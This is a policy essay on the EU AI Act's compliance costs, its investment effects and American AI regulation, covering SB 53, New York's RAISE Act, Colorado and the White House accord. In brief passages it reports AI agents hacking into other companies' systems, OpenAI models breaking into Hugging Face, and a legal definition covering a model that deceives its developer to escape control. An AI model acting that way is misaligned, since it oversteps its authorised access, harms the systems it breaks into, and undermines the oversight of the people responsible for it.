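Every estimate of the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk systems is a forecast, because those rules do not apply until December 2027. Most of the figures cited come from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out for the European Commission in late 2020. They assumed that a typical AI system costs €170,000 to develop, estimated how long each task in the law would take, and priced staff time at €32 an hour. After adding outside services and some extra staff, they estimated a cost of €29,277 a year for each system, or 17 per cent of its development cost.

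A careful company would do some of this work anyway, so the researchers assumed that existing practice could save a company at most half the cost, and less in industries that work with less data. They projected an average saving of 36 per cent for 2025, which would bring the cost down to €18,629, or 11 per cent of the system's development cost.

The European Commission's own estimate, in its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the provider. It separately estimated that human oversight would cost the customer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. An outside review of the documents, where required, would add €3,000 to €7,500. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission left out some costs that its own contractors had counted. The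 Commission's internal scrutiny board gave the draft assessment a negative opinion but later passed a revised version.

The largest omission was the quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Every provider of a high-risk system must have one. The contractors estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product through assessment, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff said that including these costs would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures, according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a Wired article reposted by the think tank ITIF. Their claim is plausible for makers of medical devices, but much less so for a young software company like the one in Bengaluru.

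The contractors' figure is rather shaky. It comes mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching a medical device. Six of the eleven people who gave written feedback at a workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic. The figure also includes fees for outside auditors, whom most providers won't need because they can assess themselves. Without those fees, the initial cost falls to between €124,900 and €224,900.

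Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Most of the experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and they expected testing to cost more than assumed. Auditors have also become more expensive. BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act, whereas the contractors assumed €1,550. The contractors also left out the cost of delay, which could be the largest cost for a start-up with a few months' money left.

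The table below uses the contractors' figures to estimate roughly what the law would cost a small company and a large one. The small company has 50 employees, no quality management system and one high-risk system, which it assesses itself. The large company already has a quality management system and sells ten high-risk systems. Both estimates use the full €29,277 per system, with no deduction for what companies already do.

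| Company | Cost in the first year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small, revenue of €10 million | €185,000–260,000 | 1.8–2.6% |
| Small, revenue of €2 million | €185,000–260,000 | 9–13% |
| Large, revenue of €1 billion | €500,000–700,000 | 0.05–0.07% |

The cost estimate for the large company is probably too low, since the figures for updating procedures and training staff are based on a company of 100 people. But even if the cost were ten times higher, it would be well under 1 per cent of revenue. Kratsios's claim that regulation favours incumbents is therefore right about these duties. After the first year, the small company's cost falls to about €92,000 a year. A business with sales of €10 million could manage that, but one with sales of €2 million might not.

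Small companies get some help. Under the original Act, companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of less than €2 million could use a simplified quality management system, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending this to small and medium-sized companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The proposal is sensible because the quality management system accounts for most of a small company's compliance costs. Small companies also get priority in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, but only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU, so the Bengaluru start-up would have to open one to qualify.

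For makers of general-purpose models, compliance costs very little compared with building the model. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on an earlier draft of these rules, assumes that compliance would take five people three months of full-time work per model. At €400,000 a year each, that would come to €500,000, or 0.5% of the cost of a model that took €100 million to develop. The memo also allows for outside evaluations, which would add to this.

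### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost to the whole economy is far too high. Mueller (2021) claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson call "a high-profile US lobbyist".

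CEPS responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI in Europe, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The arithmetic supports this. The contractors' higher forecast of European AI investment for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17 per cent of that is €31 billion. If only a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, as the contractors assumed, and companies already do part of the work, their figures give a cost of €2.4 billion over the same five years. Assessments by outside bodies would raise it to €4.4 billion. The predicted fall in investment seems to come from the same 17 per cent, not from evidence of how investors behave.

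Mueller made a stronger point in the Wired article, where he said that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. The German organisation appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022 and judged that between a third and a half of them would have high-risk systems under the drafts of the law at the time. Start-ups that answer a survey about regulation may be unusually worried about it, and the final law has exemptions that those drafts lacked. But if the same proportion applied to AI in general, the €2.4 billion would become €8 billion to €12 billion.

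Mueller's figure for small companies is also better supported than his critics suggested. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost of a high-risk system at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company. That is close to the top of the contractors' range for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system, although an EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure was false. Mueller wrongly applied it to companies with up to 50 employees, for which the contractors' maximum was €319,000.

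### What happened after the GDPR

A law can do more harm by deterring companies than by raising their costs. Some of the people the contractors interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI altogether. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission ignored this effect when it assessed the law. The estimates above also leave it out, because a company that never launches a product spends nothing on compliance.

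Economists have found evidence that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, reduced venture investment in European technology companies. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law began to apply on 25 May 2018. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones, and the average deal became smaller. These changes are a sign of the law's effect if deals in the two places had been following similar trends beforehand.

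In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run.

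Both results have weaknesses. If investors moved money from Europe to the US, the European figure would fall and the American one would rise, so the gap between them would be larger than Europe's actual loss. Jia, Jin and Wagman also measured the short run, when investors might have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would apply the law. The app store is global, and most developers could have European users, so there was no comparable group of apps that the law didn't affect. Neither study estimated the value of the privacy that Europeans gained.

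Like the GDPR, the AI Act imposes fixed costs, applies to foreign companies, and uses vague terms that leave small companies unsure what it requires, which should worry its supporters. But the GDPR applied to almost every business that held personal data, while the Act imposes few or no requirements on most AI systems. A company that sells hiring software to large employers also has more revenue to protect than the developer of a free flashlight app, who could withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer. It is therefore reasonable to expect the Act to discourage some high-risk products, but it seems unlikely to cut total AI investment by a quarter.

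### Investment and products since the AI Act

It is too early to measure how the high-risk duties affect investment, although investors may already be reacting to the prospect of them. In appliedAI's survey, 16 per cent of the start-ups said they might stop developing AI or move out of the EU. This is a warning, but people who oppose a rule have an incentive to exaggerate their response to it, and they can threaten to leave without following through.

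Industry-wide figures do not help much either. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a widely used index of AI hiring, whose median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and almost 8 in 2025. The release of ChatGPT eighteen months before the rise is a more likely cause than the AI Act, which came into force in 2024. The index may also partly reflect how its makers measure hiring.

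The problem with investment totals is that a few enormous deals dominate them. According to the same paper, such deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. IT infrastructure appeared to take 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28 per cent among EU members, because most of the money came from one entry in the data. If a company like Mistral raised a large sum one year and nothing the next, Europe's total could fall sharply without any change in the law.

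The evidence that products reach Europe late is stronger, but the best-documented delays came from laws other than the AI Act. Two arose under the GDPR. Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025.

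Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple was also in a dispute with the Commission over that law and had an interest in making Europeans notice the law's drawbacks. But European customers had to wait, whether or not Apple could have complied sooner.

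These cases are evidence against the EU's digital laws as a group. A country that copied only the AI Act would not adopt the rules that caused these delays, but it could cause new delays if its own regulators were slow to explain what they required. The risk would be greater for a small country, which has less leverage over foreign companies.

### How far Europe trails

Europe is far behind in AI investment. According to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), venture capitalists invested $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. That is about $18 for each European and $200 for each American. Csernatoni also reports that 73 per cent of foundation models since 2017 have come from the United States. Spending plans for 2026 are even more lopsided. Four American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion in that year alone, while the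 €200 billion Macron cited for Europe consists of commitments over an unspecified period.

India attracts much less private AI investment than Europe. Stanford University's AI Index put the 2024 total at $109 billion in the United States and a little over $1 billion in India, which is less than a dollar for each Indian. Reliance and Adani pledged sums at the summit that would greatly increase India's total if spent, though data centres are a different kind of investment from start-ups. India has no AI law like the EU's, so the absence of one is not enough to attract capital.

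The gap in adoption is harder to measure. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025 and that the American figure is "closer to 80%". These numbers almost certainly measure different things. The European figure comes from official statistics on companies with at least ten employees. The American figure resembles those from surveys that ask managers, often at large companies, whether their organisation uses AI anywhere. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses of every size in the first half of 2025 whether they used AI to produce goods or services, fewer than 10 per cent said yes.

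The official statistics that would put Europe ahead of the United States in AI use are not a reliable comparison, because the American survey included very small firms and asked a narrower question. Europe's figures are comparable from year to year, and the share of European companies using AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025. The Act has therefore not stopped them from taking up AI, though they might have done so faster without it.

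India has no official figure comparable to either of these. In a survey that IBM published in early 2024, before the AI Act came into force, 59 per cent of large Indian companies said they were actively using AI, compared with 26 per cent in France and 28 per cent in Spain. The survey covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees, so it left out the small businesses where most Indians work, but it suggests that big companies in India were already adopting AI without American advice.

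### Bradford's argument and the timing

The investment gap is older than the AI Act. The 2023 figures come from the year before the Act took effect, and Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giant companies before the GDPR applied. Investors could have anticipated the AI Act from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and Europe had a weaker privacy law from 1995, but neither would explain a venture capital ratio of more than eight to one.

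The size of the gap also limits how much of it the Act could explain. Suppose the Act had already reduced AI venture investment in Europe by a quarter, roughly the effect on deals that Jia, Jin and Wagman found for the GDPR. Without the Act, the EU would have attracted about $10.7 billion in 2023, still less than a sixth of the American total.

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", called the choice between regulation and innovation "a false choice" on a panel at the New Delhi summit (transcript in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth*). She attributed Europe's lag to other causes. Companies struggle to expand across 27 distinct national markets. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, while the United States has more than half. European law and culture punish failure, whereas innovators need a second chance. The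 United States has also attracted talented people from all over the world, including many Indian engineers.

Bankruptcy law illustrates one of these causes. An engineer in Milan who risks years of debt if her start-up fails may well stay in her job at a bank. An engineer in California who can clear her debts quickly will be more willing to start a company, and her next investor may regard a failure as experience. This difference affects all start-ups, including those that no AI law covers.

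Bradford is persuasive about the gap as a whole, but some of her causes are not separate from regulation. European markets stay distinct partly because national governments add their own rules, a problem Draghi complained about with the GDPR. Venture capital is a result of success as well as a cause, since investors put money where earlier investments paid off. If regulation made European start-ups less profitable, it would reduce the supply of capital, and Bradford would then attribute that effect to scarce capital instead of regulation.

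A critic can also accept Bradford's whole explanation and still oppose the Act for adding a burden to companies already held back by other problems. European start-ups have less money than American ones, so a €200,000 bill hurts them more. Csernatoni mostly agrees with Bradford and considers weak investment and divided markets the larger problems. But she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they start. That reputation could reduce investment even in AI that the Act hardly affects.

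This reply is the relevant one for a government considering a similar law, because that government needs to know how much investment it would lose by adopting the law, not why Europe trails the United States. A loss of even 5 or 10 per cent could be serious for a country with little investment to begin with. Bradford did not recommend copying the Act. She thought India should take the parts that serve its needs and adapt them to its own priorities.

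Another panelist, the economist Ufuk Akcigit, doubted that AI would bring dynamism to economies that had lacked it. In developing countries, he said, the best predictor of a company's size used to be the size of the owner's family or the number of sons. An owner who trusts only relatives to manage the business will not expand it far, whatever the law on AI. Where this is true, a light-touch AI law would do little for growth by itself, and there would be fewer ambitious start-ups for a strict law to discourage.

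### A study that could separate the causes

A simple comparison of Europe and America cannot isolate the Act's effect, because the two also differ in all the ways Bradford listed. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of AI within each economy. Start-ups that make hiring software will have heavy obligations in the EU from December 2027, while those that make software for managing warehouse stock will have almost none. Both kinds face the same capital markets, bankruptcy law and shortage of talent.

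Suppose that after the duties begin, the number of venture deals for hiring software in Europe falls by 10 per cent, while deals for stock software rise by 5 per cent. That is a gap of 15 percentage points, but investors everywhere might be shifting from hiring software to stock software. If American deals rise by 10 per cent for hiring software and 15 per cent for stock software, the wider trend accounts for 5 of those points, and the remaining 10 are an estimate of the Act's effect. Economists call this design a triple difference. It works best with the number of deals, because one huge investment could distort their total value.

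Researchers can start testing whether the high-risk duties discourage investors before the duties take effect in December 2027. The Commission proposed a delay to the duties in November 2025, and legislators agreed to it in May 2026. If the prospect of the duties was discouraging investors, hiring-software companies in Europe should have found it easier to raise money after that news than stock-software companies did. Researchers can make another comparison between December 2027 and August 2028, when the duties will apply to hiring software but not yet to AI in products such as lifts.

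Even this design could understate the harm if Europe's reputation frightens investors away from all European AI, because investment in stock software would fall too. It could also overstate the harm if companies redesign their products to escape the high-risk label, since investment would appear to fall when it had only moved. Data on venture deals also wouldn't show which foreign companies keep a product out of Europe, so researchers would have to record launch dates as well.

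The European Commission expects to evaluate the AI Act in 2029 (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). By then the duties for the listed high-risk areas will have applied for one to two years. The evaluation will be much more useful if someone records, before those duties begin, which European start-ups make high-risk systems and how much money they are raising.

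## Whether the United States does without such rules

In September 2026 the United States hosted the G20, a group of large economies, for an innovation summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles there. According to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, governments that sign up agree to apply their existing laws to AI and to write new ones only where AI creates a "novel" situation that those laws cannot cover. China reportedly joined, though Beijing did not immediately confirm it.

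Kratsios asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, what foreign governments should do. According to Axios' *EU tech chief*, Musk said new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal" and that in the EU they are generally default illegal. That is not true of the AI Act, which lets a company release even the most powerful model without asking permission. Musk may have been thinking of rockets and cars, but SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket from Florida too.

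Virkkunen, who spoke later, thought the two systems differ little in practice, according to Stan (2026) in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. In her view, Europe regulates in advance, while America reaches similar protections through court cases and hundreds of state rules. If she is right, Kratsios was advising other governments to do without protections that his own country has.

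### What American courts add

Stan tested her claim against the events of that week. On 31 August the European Commission had placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The next day it used the AI Act to send more than 30 AI providers questions, mostly about safety and copyright. In the United States, Meta had settled in August with 51 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories. It agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook at night and to limit them to two hours a day.

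The settlement only partly supports Virkkunen. It shows that American officials can force a very large company to change its product without a new law. But it concerns social media, binds only Meta, and came after teenagers had used the product for years without those limits.

A lawsuit over hiring software is closer to the subject of the AI Act. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from the American company Workday and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, he argues that the software's screening discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim.

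American court procedure can help a rejected applicant uncover discrimination that she could not see from her own case. She can demand the company's records before trial, and her lawyers may work for a share of the winnings. A large award can also push other companies to check their own software. But the judge in Mobley's case took two years to decide who could join it, and had not yet decided whether the software discriminated. A company that obeyed the AI Act would have to test for bias before the first applicant was rejected.

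### State laws on the most powerful models

Virkkunen's claim is most accurate for the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the law covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

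The table compares the laws of California and New York with the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
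| What they must publish | A summary of the training content | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

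The EU's law covers more companies than California's SB 53. Ten thousand chips would cross the EU's threshold in twelve days and California's in about four months, and even then a developer without large revenues would escape most of California's duties. The EU's law also includes copyright duties, which SB 53 does not.

However, California requires more openness than the EU. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to design. In the EU, developers send most comparable documents to the AI Office without publishing them.

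SB 53 also covers risks from models that developers use only inside the company, which the AI Act may miss. Developers must consider these risks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, a stage that the EU law generally exempts. But California's duty to report critical incidents might not have applied to the break-in either, because the law's definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

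The EU has stricter rules than California on what developers must do about risk. It requires them to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A company could comply by making undemanding promises and keeping them, as long as it covered the topics on the state's list and did not mislead anyone. California's attorney general can seek a fine but cannot take the model off the market.

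A developer with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €3 billion in Europe for one breach, roughly three thousand times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Such a company takes in more than $1 million every ten minutes, so a Californian fine would hurt it mainly through the publicity, or because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the violation in a lawsuit.

Illinois goes further on audits than any of the three laws in the table. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could notice that a company is ignoring its own framework, which outsiders would otherwise learn only from a leak or an accident.

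Together, these laws give the largest American developers duties much like the EU's, with weaker penalties. Kratsios could not accurately tell a foreign government that America's leading companies had succeeded without any such law, since they now have to comply with California's. The companies did grow large before California's law existed, but they also grew large before the AI Act existed.

### Colorado's retreat

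Virkkunen's claim is much weaker for AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules was a law that Colorado passed in 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. It would have required developers and their customers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Customers would also have had to assess a system's impact and, where possible, let people appeal to a human.

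Those duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to the end of June 2026. Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

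Colorado's retreat is some evidence for the American case. A prosperous state with a large technology industry passed a law like the EU's and then gave it up. When Polis signed the law, he already had doubts about it and asked legislators to revise it. But a state facing a federal lawsuit has reasons to back down even if its law is workable. Like the EU's postponement, the change also came before the duties took effect, so nobody can say what they would have cost companies or how many people they would have protected.

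The Bengaluru start-up would therefore face very different rules if it sold its hiring tool in America. Many employers would be subject only to general laws against discrimination. Since July 2023, however, New York City has enforced a rule that employers may use this kind of tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the result. In that respect the city is stricter than the EU, where the start-up would assess its own tool. Elsewhere in the country, the start-up might need a lawyer just to find out what the rules are, the problem Brunner said Europe had avoided.

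### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to end the patchwork of state AI laws through preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Congress has so far refused, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

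None of this is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A president can instruct federal officials and sometimes withhold money, but cannot repeal a California law. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, has repeatedly argued this, and EPIC denies that the Federal Trade Commission has the power either. The courts have not yet settled the matter. Meanwhile, the threat of a lawsuit can influence a state, as may have happened in Colorado.

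Congress has a narrower proposal before it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

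The bill may change again. On 19 November Trahan called for a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Developers would then have to meet Illinois's audit requirement as well as the federal standard, so they would not get the single rule book that Kratsios wants. But according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan's version probably has better prospects in the new Congress.

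The dispute is not only between the parties. GMF's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, an account of a study tour by members of the European Parliament, describes a group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, that wants mandatory testing and government approval for dangerous models. It also reports that many federal legislators want one national rule, while many state legislators want to keep their powers.

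As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on AI, but it does have a federal law that covers one use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. India and the EU have since acted against the same abuse.

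So the American safeguards that Virkkunen cited exist largely against the administration's wishes. When Kratsios advises other governments not to write new AI rules, he is describing the policy he would like America to have. American companies now operate under its actual policy, which is a compromise between Washington, the states and the courts.

### Federal testing and the June directive

The federal government also reviews some advanced models before release. Under a voluntary framework, a developer may give officials access for up to 30 days, Axios reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, confirmed that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model and said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials look for or what they do if they find it.

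The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the centre.

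The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or withhold results that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, which OpenAI has also asked for.

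The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. While the centre keeps its reports private, people choosing an AI model cannot look up its findings as car buyers can look up crash-test results. That secrecy is unlikely to build the public trust that Kratsios called for in New Delhi.

The US government nevertheless made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, through a directive based on export controls rather than an AI law. The directive was more drastic than anything the Commission has done under the AI Act. Kratsios praises sector rules because companies can predict them, but a company would find it hard to predict a directive like that one. The AI Act at least sets out in advance what the Commission may demand and why.

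### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump had lunch with technology executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Trump signed it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. All six companies are American, and no foreign government took part.

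The accord is one page long and voluntary. The companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. They will work with "independent auditors" to check that systems behave as their designers intended, and try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

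Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though a constitution is enforced by courts. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Trump spoke of a possible ten-person board to police AI safety. Soon afterwards he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

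Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he thought the accord was enough. The accord's text does mention future "laws or regulations", so the signatories have not ruled them out.

The accord could still do some good. A company that has publicly promised outside audits will find it awkward to refuse them, and six fierce competitors may find it easier to accept a burden if their rivals accept it too. The administration accepts much of the substance of the EU's duties for the most powerful models but objects to making it compulsory. The accord covers outside evaluation, internal controls and protection against hacking, which all appear in some form among those duties.

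Within a week, Indian experts were discussing whether their country should adopt something similar. According to a PTI report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), they thought it should instead have a framework suited to its languages, its scale, and an industry that mostly builds applications. They wanted the framework to include commitments from everyone involved and to address deepfakes and cyberattacks, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

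They had a practical reason to look beyond the American text. It is mainly a promise by companies that build the most powerful models, and few Indian companies build such models. An Indian version would have to cover firms that adapt other people's models for banks, schools or farmers. The Indian government would also have less to bargain with than Trump, who can restrict these companies' exports and decides much of what the US government buys from them.

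### Narrow duties and broad ones

The best American reply to Virkkunen is that she was comparing different kinds of law. A government could approve of California's SB 53 and still sensibly reject the EU AI Act. SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of companies with revenues above $500 million, which can easily afford to write a safety framework. The EU AI Act also applies to a 50-person company that makes hiring software. The Bengaluru start-up would have no duties under SB 53, but it might spend a tenth of its first-year revenue on complying with the EU's high-risk rules.

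This is a good reply, and Colorado's retreat strengthens it. It also fits the Carolina Principles, since a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is a fair example of a "novel" problem. But as a reason not to copy the EU, it applies to only part of the AI Act. The chapter on general-purpose models is similar in scope to the state laws, and a government could adopt something like it without the high-risk rules. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, urged governments at the same G20 summit to establish safety testing for AI.

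It would also be harder for US officials to praise California's law abroad as a model of restraint, because they would have to explain why the federal government wants the power to override it. The administration's order against state AI laws applies to any it finds "onerous", with no general exception for laws that burden only a few very large companies.

The United States also regulates the rest of the economy. American employers and lenders may not discriminate, whether or not they use AI, and in some cases a company can owe large damages for a defective product. These laws are at least as broad as the AI Act. Complying with them costs less in advance, because nobody has to file documents before a sale, but a careless company can pay far more afterwards. As Virkkunen said, the two systems differ largely in timing.

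### Countries without American courts

If a country with a single parliament and slow courts follows the American advice and passes no AI law, it will not end up with the American system. It will have no state legislatures to act when the national one does not, and no group of attorneys general to force Meta to change its product. If a hiring tool gives mothers lower scores, a rejected applicant may be unable to obtain the company's records, find a lawyer who will work without upfront payment, or join her claim with thousands of others.

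India is in an intermediate position. It has state legislatures and independent courts, but the courts have more than 50 million cases pending. Its sector regulators could protect borrowers and investors, but not job applicants. Light upfront regulation is riskier where people have little chance of compensation after they are harmed.

Such a country could make up for this without copying the EU. It could let people sue as a group, let courts order companies to disclose their records, or fund a consumer authority that can bring cases itself. These reforms would also help people wronged by a bank or employer that hadn't used AI. But they would take years, and a government that cannot staff its courts may find it easier to require a bias test for a few sensitive uses of AI.

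Some American safeguards reach other countries. If a developer makes a model safer to comply with SB 53, customers in Kenya usually get the same safer model, and anyone can read the developer's published framework. The benefit is greatest for catastrophic risks because the precautions are in the model itself, whereas a state's hiring rules don't protect applicants in Kenya.

Foreign governments have no control over those safeguards, though, and Congress could replace them with weaker ones. Incident reports go to officials in California and New York, who have no general duty to pass them on. Another government could ask the developers for copies of the documents they already prepare for American states. This would be very little extra work for the companies, but the government would need at least a short AI law of its own to require it.

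## What other governments have done

Several governments had already written AI laws when Sriram Krishnan spoke in New Delhi. South Korea's had been in effect for four weeks, and Vietnam's took effect nine days after Kratsios's speech. Both laws resemble the EU AI Act in places but are far from copies of it. CEPA wrote after the summit that, in contrast to earlier European digital rules, "few are rushing to copy the continent's AI Act".

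### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes the two ways EU rules reach other countries. First, companies may find it cheaper to follow a European rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Apple, for example, had until the end of 2024 to put a USB-C socket in the phones it sold in Europe, and in 2023 it changed new iPhones worldwide. Second, legislatures copy European rules into national law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows a European rule at home would like its local competitors to bear the same cost.

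Bradford thinks the company route works only if the EU has a market that companies can't afford to leave, strict rules, and officials able to enforce them. The rules must also protect people who stay put, such as consumers, rather than investors, who can move their money elsewhere. And it must be difficult or expensive for companies to treat European customers differently from everyone else.

The GDPR, the EU's data privacy law, spread through both company policy and other countries' laws. In 2018, Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to customers around the world. That August, Brazil passed a privacy law with many of the same features, less than three months after the GDPR began to apply.

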